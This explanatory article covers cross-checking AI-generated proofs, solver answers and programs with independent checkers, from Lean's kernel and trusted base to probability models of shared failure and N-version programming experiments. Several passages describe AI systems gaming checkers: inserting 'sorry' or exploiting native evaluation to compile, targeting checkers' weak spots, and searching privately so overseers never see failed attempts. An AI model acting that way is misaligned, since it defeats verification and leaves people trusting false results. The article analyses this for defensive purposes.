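# Cross-checking AI-generated results across independent verification systems

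## What is being checked, and where an error can get through

Cross-checking an AI-generated result means checking it again with a different tool. The result may be a mathematical proof, a solver's answer or a computer program. The second tool may be another proof checker, another solver, a second version of the program or a new set of tests. People do this to reduce undetected errors, which are wrong results that pass every check applied to them. How much it helps depends on what the two checks have in common.

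The main tool for checking proofs is the proof assistant. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Each proof assistant works in a foundation, a fixed logic with its axioms. According to the rough grouping in *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn 2024), Mizar and Metamath use set theory, HOL Light and Isabelle use simple type theory (higher-order logic), and Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use dependent type theory. In set theory, every object is a set. In type theory, every expression has a type, and an expression that breaks the typing rules counts as a syntax error.

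AI has made formal proofs much longer and much faster to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines, according to Hales. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Nobody will referee such a proof line by line, so belief in the theorem depends on the checks.

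### One theorem, from claim to verdict

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, prove a theorem small enough to follow all the way through. It concerns a cipher that encrypts a single bit by combining it with a key bit, using the operation XOR, which gives "true" when the two bits differ. With the names changed a little:

```
def enc (msg key : Bool) : Bool := Bool.xor msg key

theorem roundtrip (msg key : Bool) : enc (enc msg key) key = msg := by
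  cases msg <;> cases key <;> rfl
```

The informal claim that encrypting a bit twice with the same key gives the bit back is true. But somebody who wanted to know whether the cipher keeps messages secret has asked for the wrong theorem, and no later step can reveal that mistake.

Everything between `theorem` and `:= by` is the formal statement, and its meaning depends on the definition of `enc`. If the AI had written `msg` instead of `Bool.xor msg key` in that definition, the function would return the message unencrypted, but the theorem would still be true and the same proof would still work. Other misstatements are exposed when someone tries to prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles in Lean as a statement but is false, because Lean's natural numbers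 include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no valid proof, so the attempt to prove it exposes the error, and the misstatements to worry about are those that can be proved.

The last line of the example is the proof script. `cases` splits the problem according to whether a bit is true or false, which makes four cases for two bits, and `rfl` closes each case by calculation. These commands, called tactics, are small programs that build proofs. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. A script can still be incomplete, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. The reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The user has to ask Lean for a list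 of the axioms behind the theorem to detect this. A script may also declare an axiom that assumes the conclusion, and because tactics are programs, a hostile one can tamper with the machine that runs it.

Lean's elaborator next turns the script into a fully expanded proof. It removes the notation, fills in whatever the author left implicit and outputs one explicit term in a much simpler core language. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, this simplicity allows the kernel to be very small. But the elaborator also expands the statement, and its meaning can change in the process. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows this with two lines of code. The first makes `+` on natural numbers stand for multiplication, and the second proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The proof is valid, since 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's ordinary commands for inspecting a theorem still display `1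 + 0 = 0`, and lean4checker, a tool that reruns stored proofs through the kernel, reports no error.

An exporter can then write the expanded proof to an export file, which programs outside Lean can read. According to the developers' guide *Export format*, the exporter does not need to be trusted, because the outside checker prints back the declarations it has checked and a person can compare them with the intended ones. If the exporter had garbled `enc`, the printout would show it. Numbers and text are an exception because checkers handle them with built-in shortcuts. *Future work and open issues* records that the Lean community has not settled how to confirm that the file's definitions match those shortcuts without trusting the exporter. The bit theorem uses neither numbers nor text, but much of mathematics uses numbers.

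The kernel, the small checker at the core of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects each proof, so the correctness of every accepted proof depends on it. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the expanded proof and compares it with the statement. For the bit theorem, it confirms that the cases cover every combination of bits and that both sides have the same value in each case. An error can get through if the kernel has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug is serious for every theorem, because the logic allows anything to be proved from a contradiction. Xena mentions that Lean has had at least one.

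The kernel is also a program, so its result depends on the C++ compiler that built it and on the operating system and processor that run it. A miscompiled comparison or a flipped bit in memory could in principle make the kernel accept a proof it should reject. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the operating system and the hardware among the things a user must trust even for exported proofs.

### Why checking is easier than finding

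Finding a proof requires choosing at every step among a huge number of lemmas and rearrangements, most of which lead nowhere, while checking one only requires confirming that each step obeys the rules. For example, Freer and Subramanian define *n* as odd if some *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the prover supplies *k* = 1, and the checker does one multiplication and one addition. A much larger example is Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which more than 700 people have written since 2017. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for Lean checkers, the official kernel checks the whole library, a 5.9-gigabyte export, in about 34 minutes of processor time.

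An easier check can still take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires running the tactics as well as the kernel, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

This difference in difficulty lets people accept a proof from a source they have no reason to trust. *What is the kernel?* uses Adam Chlipala's definition of the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if it produces proofs in a small core language, however complicated the procedures that search for them. A bug in the search then at worst makes a proof fail. The small language also makes it possible for outsiders to write their own kernels for it.

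In some other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, a program can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, and the system need not keep the proof afterwards. The course notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describe both designs and point out that neither is automatically sound. But keeping the proof makes a second check much simpler to arrange, since another program can read the file.

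### The trusted base and the two kinds of mistake

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a passed check to mean that the result is right. For the exported bit theorem, it contains Lean's logic, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system, the hardware, and a person's reading of the statement and of `enc`. The tactics and the AI that wrote the script are outside it. Freer and Subramanian put the kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, while van Doorn (2025) guesses about 20,000 and adds that the border between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp.

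A proof can also enlarge the trusted base by using native evaluation, in which Lean runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the output as fact. According to Freer and Subramanian, this can be up to 10,000 times faster, but it requires trusting the Lean compiler. The Lean Language Reference says that in versions of Lean up to 4.28, outside checkers could not check such proofs because they had no access to that compiler.

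A check can make a false acceptance, passing a wrong result, or a false rejection, failing a correct one. The Arena measures both by running each checker on invalid and valid proofs. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. This order is sensible because a false rejection prompts someone to investigate, while a false acceptance leaves no sign that anything is wrong. However, the ranking covers only the kernel's part of the chain. If `enc` returns the message unencrypted, a faultless kernel correctly accepts the theorem, but the result is still a false acceptance for the people who rely on the cipher.

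If people treat a result as established only when two checkers both accept it, the second checker can remove false acceptances, and the only errors it can add are false rejections. For an important theorem, this is usually worth the time people spend working out why the two programs disagree.

AI makes false acceptance more likely than the record of human use would suggest. Mathematicians who write proofs in good faith seldom trigger an obscure fault in a checker, but an AI system rewarded by its developers for passing the check may try a vast number of candidate proofs, and it is rewarded for any that the checker accepts, valid or not. Freer and Subramanian observe that a language model will find workarounds that compile, such as inserting `sorry` or exploiting native evaluation, even without any intent to deceive. The Lean Language Reference therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs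 as "malicious", together with code written to trick the user. In December 2025, Rute (2025) still described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI systems have since produced far more Lean code than anyone had seen by then.

### Solvers' answers and tested programs

A solver takes a question in a fixed formal language and searches for the answer automatically. The simplest kind, a SAT solver, takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. For the bit theorem, the question is whether there are bits `msg` and `key` for which `enc (enc msg key) key` differs from `msg`. If a solver answered yes and named two bits, anyone could check the answer by plugging them in. The right answer is no, which gives the user no values to check. The user must trust the solver, run another one, or demand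 a certificate, which is a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check. Someone also has to encode the question first, and if they typed "equals" for "differs from", every correct solver would answer yes.

People mostly check programs with tests. A test runs the program on an input, and the test oracle is whatever decides if the output is correct. Four tests cover every case for the one-bit cipher, but a version with a 128-bit message and a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so tests can only sample them. The oracle can also be wrong. An oracle that encrypts a message twice and compares the result with the original will pass a program that returns every message unchanged, for the same reason that the theorem held under the bad definition of `enc`.

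Tests and proofs can also be combined. The developers of Lean describe an AI that converted zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI also proved that decompressing the code's output returns the original data. Amazon's Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what, has two implementations, 15,700 lines of production code in Rust and a 1,700-line model in Lean. Freer and Subramanian report that 100 million tests a night compare the two, and that the Lean model revealed four bugs that testing had missed.

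### What each second check changes

The table matches six kinds of second check to the steps of the chain. Errors in the middle column may show up as a disagreement between the two checks, while errors in the right-hand column pass through both.

| Second check | Steps it varies | Steps it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|
| Another kernel, reading the same export file | Kernel; often its programming language and compiler | Informal claim, formal statement, library definitions, expanded proof, export file, foundation; usually operating system and hardware |
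| Another foundation, in a different proof assistant | Foundation, kernel, library; also the proof script, if somebody writes a new proof | Informal claim and people's reading of it; after an automatic translation, also the original formal statement and its definitions |
| Another formal statement of the same claim | Formal statement and the definitions specific to it | Informal claim, foundation, basic library, kernel, compiler, hardware; also any misreading, if one person or model wrote both statements |
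| Another solver | Search method and solver code | The question and its encoding as a formula; any preprocessing code or libraries that both solvers use |
| Another implementation of a program | Program code; often algorithm, programming language and compiler | Specification, including its gaps and mistakes; test inputs; any libraries that both versions call |
| Another test oracle | The rule that decides if an output is correct | Program under test, test inputs, the specification behind both oracles, compiler, hardware |

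The middle column gives the best case, which real checkers may not reach. Lean4lean, for example, is a Lean kernel written in a different programming language from the official one, but according to the Lean Kernel Arena's page on it, its code derives directly from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs.

The faulty `enc` shows how much the choice of row matters. Every other kernel would accept the theorem, and so would a different proof assistant that received it by automatic translation. A second author who formalized the cipher from its informal description would probably write XOR, and comparing the two definitions would then reveal the fault. If the error is instead a soundness bug in the kernel, another kernel might reject the proof, but a second author's version would go through the same faulty kernel.

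## How much a second check can help: the probability of shared failure

Suppose that each of two checkers passes one wrong result in a thousand. If the checkers fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to pass a wrong result because the first has passed it, we can multiply the two rates, and one wrong result in a million gets past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second check catches nothing that the first missed, and one wrong result in a thousand still gets through.

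Engineers of safety systems hoped that programs would fail independently, because they could then demonstrate very high reliability with much less testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 realistic inputs without a failure before testers can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in a thousand. The number of inputs is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so a target of one in a million would take about 4.6 million. If two programs failed independently, engineers could run a much shorter test on each and multiply the two failure rates to get the probability that both fail on the same input.

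The probability models in this field describe versions, which are programs that different teams write to the same specification. A version fails on an input if it handles that input wrongly. The models also apply to checkers, for which the inputs that matter most are wrong results. A checker fails on a wrong result if it accepts it.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why two programs tend to fail together even if the programmers never communicate. Their model treats both the input and the program as random. The frequency of each input *x* depends on how people use the program. The program is random because nobody knows in advance which of many possible programs a team will write or what faults it will contain. Eckhardt and Lee define θ(*x*) as the proportion of these possible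 programs that fail on *x*. Later authors call this proportion the difficulty of *x*.

If two teams work in complete isolation, their mistakes on any one input are independent, so both versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². But the next input could be an easy one or a difficult one, so the overall probability is an average over all inputs. With E for this average:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

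P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input, and the last step rearranges its definition. The term (E[θ])² is the naive answer. Variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as the naive answer implies. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

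Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the second condition holds, and therefore that the other coin also lands tails.

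The gap is much larger when a few inputs are very difficult and the rest are easy. This seems a realistic picture of proof checking, where most wrong proofs contain ordinary mistakes and a few touch an obscure corner of the logic. Suppose that θ is 0.1 for 1% of wrong proofs and 0.0001 for the rest. Then:

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

A single checker passes about 11 wrong proofs in 10,000, and about one in 10,000 gets past two checkers. The second checker cuts the rate 11-fold, but the remaining rate is still 83 times what it would be if the checkers failed independently. This is because 91% of the wrong proofs that get past one checker come from the difficult 1%, where the other checker also has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A third checker would reduce the rate about tenfold again, to one in 100,000.

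Even an elevenfold gain is not guaranteed. Littlewood and his co-authors give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037, although independence predicts 0.0000336. Almost all the failures come from two inputs, on which a randomly chosen program has a 60% and a 70% chance of failing, so a second program usually fails on them too.

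Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied systems that take a majority vote. In one of their examples, with difficulties of up to 10%, five versions fail about 100 times less often than one. If the versions failed independently, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Adding voters can also make a system worse. If more than half of the possible programs fail on some input, extra voters make a wrong majority more likely on that input. In another of their examples, the system works best with seven versions and gets worse with more. Requiring every checker to accept a result avoids this problem, because a single rejection stops a wrong result.

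Separate teams can make the same misinterpretation because they share training, a programming language and reference materials, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). *N-version programming* is the engineering term for building a system from several versions. People who write proof kernels often learn the logic from the same few documents, so a rule that is badly explained there could mislead several of them. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson confirmed that separately written programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

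The model describes the average pair of checkers, but a particular pair may have no failing inputs in common or may fail on exactly the same ones. Measuring θ(*x*) for a real input is also hard, because it requires many separately written programs and human teams are expensive. Language models make it more practical, since they can write the same program many times at low cost. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages to test whether failures are correlated.

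### Checkers that find different errors difficult

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the processes differ. A manager might require the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods, which engineers call forced diversity. Each process then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. For a given input the failures are still independent, so the probability that both versions fail is θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*), and averaging over inputs gives:

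P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B as well. It is negative if A's difficult inputs tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which the pair never fails even though both versions may contain faults. This happens if, for every input, at least one of the two processes always produces a version that handles it correctly.

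The earlier example shows how much the overlap matters. As before, 1% of wrong proofs are difficult for each checker, which fails with probability 0.1 on those and 0.0001 on the others. The table varies how many of the difficult proofs are difficult for both checkers.

| Share of A's difficult proofs that are also difficult for B | Wrong proofs that pass both | Improvement over one checker |
|---|---|---|
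| All | 1 in 10,000 | 11 times |
| One tenth | 1 in 98,000 | 108 times |
| One hundredth (zero covariance) | 1 in 830,000 | 910 times |
| None | 1 in 4.8 million | 5,200 times |

The two checkers match the naive calculation only if they find almost none of the same proofs difficult, but they can be useful with more overlap than that. Reducing the overlap from all of the difficult proofs to one tenth of them makes the pair almost ten times less likely to fail together, about the same improvement as adding a third checker of the same kind.

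There is some evidence that covariance can be negative in practice. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to different checks on a single program. Its data came from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. In the second program, one fault escaped 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

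From these rates, the researchers calculated that two separate readings of the second program would miss 25.3% of the faults and two rounds of testing would miss 32.9%. One reading and one round of testing would miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, slightly more than the expected 19.4% but still less than two readings (23.5%) or two rounds of testing (28.2%). Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the first program shows that mixing methods can be the best choice even when their misses overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

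People rarely know the covariance when they choose their checkers. The 2001 survey by Littlewood and colleagues found no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. It also warns against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B is much less reliable than method A, B may fail on so many of A's difficult inputs that two versions built with A would make a better pair.

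Experience with faulty programs may also be a poor guide to very reliable ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, compared single versions with groups of three that took a majority vote. In one experiment's data, voting reduced failures 64-fold when a single version failed about six times in 1,000, but only about twofold when it failed four times in 100,000. Data from another experiment showed roughly the opposite trend. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging might shrink the gain from voting. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may also leave the versions with less diverse faults. This matters for proof kernels, which developers test heavily, often on the same public examples.

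### Causes that affect every checker

The two difficulty models assume that the teams work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini study what happens when they don't. Teams usually receive the same specification and corrections to it, and they may use the same test cases. These shared influences can raise the probability that two versions both fail on a given input above θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). But isolation is not always better. A correction sent to both teams may spread one person's view of the problem, but it may also remove an error that both would otherwise have made.

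Safety engineers often summarize shared causes in a single number, the beta factor. It is the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a cause which makes the other components fail too. If each of two components fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the result is about 0.00005, which is 20 times lower than for a single component and 50 times higher than if failures were independent. With β at 0.05, the improvement can never exceed 20-fold, however reliable the components are, because 5% of each component's failures are shared.

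According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment. Engineers choose a value by answering a checklist about the system's design and operation. Because these ranges apply to industrial hardware, we can infer little from them about proof checkers, but the formula still shows how a small fraction of shared failures limits the gain from a second check.

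The beta model simplifies by keeping its shared term the same however many components there are. This is right for a part that all the checkers share, such as a corrupted export file, but too pessimistic for separately written checkers that merely have similar weaknesses. In the earlier example, two checkers share 9% of their failures, which looks like a β of 0.09. The beta model would predict almost no benefit from a third checker, but the difficulty model predicts a further tenfold improvement.

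### A checker that may have no faults

Multiplying the two checkers' failure probabilities is safer when one checker is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea after Littlewood worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. The plant's main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software and has a much simpler hard-wired backup, and either can shut down the reactor. One might claim that the backup is free of faults, but nobody could plausibly claim that about the software.

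Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random input, and let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one input on which it would fail. The combination fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. This gives:

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

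*p*_A and *p*_B can be multiplied because, once both are known, A's failure on one input is no evidence about whether B is perfect. When A fails, the input is probably difficult, and a faulty B would be more likely than usual to fail on it too. But the input's difficulty does not make B more likely to have a fault, because B was either perfect or imperfect before the input arrived.

For AI-written proofs, A could be a large, fast kernel and B a very small one, or one with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Littlewood and Rushby caution that a proof of correctness does not guarantee perfection, because the specification used in the proof may be wrong.

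In practice nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and the same evidence can raise doubts about both. If A fails a test, for example, assessors may begin to suspect that the developers of A and B both misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for anything that could defeat both systems. With *P*_A and *P*_B as the assessors' estimates for everything else, the bound becomes:

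P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

Their example uses *C* = 10⁻⁵, *P*_A = 10⁻³ and *P*_B = 10⁻², for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If much more testing and analysis reduced *P*_A and *P*_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only halve because *C* would remain. British assessors commonly refuse to accept that any system has a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because they expect always to have some doubt about the requirements and other shared assumptions.

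### What happens when every checker must accept

By the same reasoning, adding checkers cannot reduce the rate of undetected error below the rate at which a part common to all the checks lets errors through. Suppose one AI-written result in 1,000 has a formal statement that is provable but does not mean what people intended, and one in 10,000 has an invalid proof that a given kernel accepts. With one kernel, about 11 results in 10,000 are undetected errors. A second kernel that fails independently reduces this to just over 10 in 10,000, and even a hundred kernels cannot reduce it below 10, because they all check the same statement. Halving the number of wrong statements would help far more than any number of extra kernels.

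Extra checkers also reject more correct results. Littlewood and Rushby describe the same trade-off for reactors: if either of two systems can order a shutdown, the plant misses fewer emergencies but has more needless shutdowns. If one checker wrongly rejects 1% of valid proofs and another wrongly rejects 2%, together they reject between 2% and 3%. The total is 2% if the second checker also rejects every valid proof that the first rejects, and 3% if they never reject the same one. Shared failures therefore reduce false rejections, although they increase false acceptances. With five checkers that each reject 1% of valid proofs, people might have to investigate up to 5% of valid proofs.

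The opposite rule, accepting a proof if any checker accepts it, would reduce false rejections, but a soundness bug in any one checker could then let a wrong proof through. A majority vote falls between the two rules.

### When an AI searches for results that pass

All the failure rates so far are averages over inputs that arrive with fixed frequencies. The 2001 survey stresses that a program's reliability depends on its environment. An AI system that generates candidates until one passes is a very different environment from a human author.

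Suppose that a search tries *n* different wrong candidates, and that each has an independent chance *q* of passing every check. The probability that at least one gets through is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a million, a thousand candidates have a 0.1% chance of producing at least one undetected error. A million candidates have a 63% chance, and ten million have a chance above 99.99%. For the pair of checkers in the earlier example, *q* is about one in 10,000, so 10,000 candidates have a 63% chance. With a single checker, about 910 would be enough. The second checker makes the search 11 times longer, which is a modest obstacle if trying each candidate takes very few resources.

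A system that learns from its results can do better than one that tries proofs at random. If it discovers which kinds of proof the checkers handle badly and tries only the difficult 1%, its chance of fooling both checkers rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. About 100 attempts would give it a 63% chance of success. Neither checker has changed, but the pair's average failure rate on ordinary wrong proofs now understates the risk by a factor of 100.

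Those figures still average over all the checkers that people might have written, whereas a real search runs against two particular programs. Each normally gives the same verdict on the same proof every time. If no wrong proof passes both, the search will fail however long it runs. If one does, a long enough search may find it, and the average failure rate mainly affects how long that takes.

This makes a possibly perfect checker especially valuable. If B is perfect, no number of attempts will get a wrong proof past it, so the chance that a search of any length succeeds is at most the chance that B is imperfect, plus *C* for shared causes. With Littlewood and Rushby's example values, this limit is about one in 100. That is much worse than the two in 100,000 they calculate for a single random input, because A's low failure rate gives little protection against a long search, which can be expected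 to find A's failures.

Disagreements between the checkers may also reveal a search for a wrong proof that passes both. In the earlier example, for every wrong proof that passes both checkers, about 20 pass exactly one. If people investigate each disagreement and repair the faulty checker, they have a good chance of stopping the search before it succeeds. This works only if they see the failed attempts. An AI with its own copies of the checkers could run the whole search in private and submit only a proof that both accept.

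## What safety engineering found about diverse redundancy

Since the late 1970s, engineers have run experiments to measure how often separately built programs fail together. Most of these experiments concern N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of UCLA proposed in 1977. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and software called the voter compares their outputs. With three versions, the voter returns any answer that at least two of them give. With two versions, it can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which version is right, so the system needs a safe fallback.

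Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two early examples of diverse redundancy. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. A lasting disagreement between them disconnected the system, and the crew could land without it. A pair of proof checkers can work like the Gothenburg signals, rejecting a proof if the two checkers disagree.

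Advocates expected diverse redundancy to save money as well as prevent failures. Testers could run two versions of a program on a huge number of inputs and assume that the output was right whenever the versions agreed, so nobody would have to work out the correct answers. Each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. Someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Both benefits depended on the versions rarely making the same mistake.

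### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor. It evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines them according to rules supplied with the input. It outputs 241 true-or-false values, the last of which is the launch decision.

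Each student worked alone, in Pascal, from a specification that researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests. Any discrepancy among the 241 output values counted as a failure. Because each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that the million inputs were equivalent to about 20 years of service.

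Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs written by students at the same university were not especially likely to fail together. For example, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those too.

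Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the isolated faults were slips, such as typing `y[i]` instead of `y[j]` in a list of six coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounded cosines gave the wrong answer. In another shared fault, programmers forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

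The specification was clear on both points, so Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. Even the participant with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

Programs can also fail together because of unrelated faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one way this happens, called error masking. Suppose a program should output "true" if any one of several conditions holds. If it gets one condition wrong, the output changes only when all the other conditions are false. A different fault in a second program is hidden in the same way, so both faults show up on the same few inputs. If the other conditions are all false on 1% of inputs, and each program independently gets its own condition wrong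 a tenth of the time, each program fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if the failures were independent. The interceptor problem contains a lot of this "or" logic, and Bishop thinks it could be close to a worst case for error masking.

### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The main objection was that the experiment had not really used N-version programming. Avizienis saw N-version programming as a disciplined process, with rules for isolation, communication and testing that he thought would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published definition and used the same communication rules as UCLA.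 They also pointed out that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. In that experiment, the average version failed on 27% of its 100 test inputs, although the researchers may have picked difficult inputs on purpose.

The critics also thought the problem too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's flight-control experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which made the programs more alike.

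UCLA reported a different result from its flight-control programs. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But the count of identical faults doesn't show whether the programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A test of independence has to count failures, and the UCLA researchers had not published failure rates.

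Later evidence supports Knight and Leveson on independence. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested a different set of programs and also rejected the assumption of independence. But Avizienis was at least partly right about process. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that the University of Iowa and Rockwell ran under a stricter version of the UCLA rules, in which no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. On average, a majority vote of three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version.

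### Later experiments

Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) report the NASA experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The experiment used 20 programs from four universities. Each program estimated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might be broken. The specification was less settled than the one for the interceptor, and *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* lists more than 200 questions the programmers asked about it.

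*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing of the 20 programs found 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12% of these were correlated, but some shared faults affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

Estimates of the benefit vary. Bishop reports that an average group of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version, while the failure rates Knight and Leveson quote for the same experiment imply a factor of 30. The benefit also depended greatly on which versions were grouped. Between 60% and 80% of the groups masked every failure, but about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

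In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) gave the same problem, with a corrected specification, to 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong. On 100,000 random inputs, 30 of the accepted programs never failed. The other four failed between 2 and 2,760 times each, and on 57 inputs two of them failed together. All 57 involved one badly written program, whose team had written intermediate results for a particular test case into the code instead of calculating them.

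If the four faulty programs had failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would predict about 63 coincident failures, which is close to the total observed. But the individual pairs did not fail independently. One pair failed together 25 times, when independence predicts eight, and another pair never failed together, when independence predicts 17. Four faulty programs are too few to say much about software in general.

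The program had to cut each sensor reading down to 12 bits, and four of the Hong Kong teams forgot to do this during development. Eleven of the NASA teams had made the same mistake 17 years earlier, on another continent and in another programming language, so even groups with very little contact can make the same mistake.

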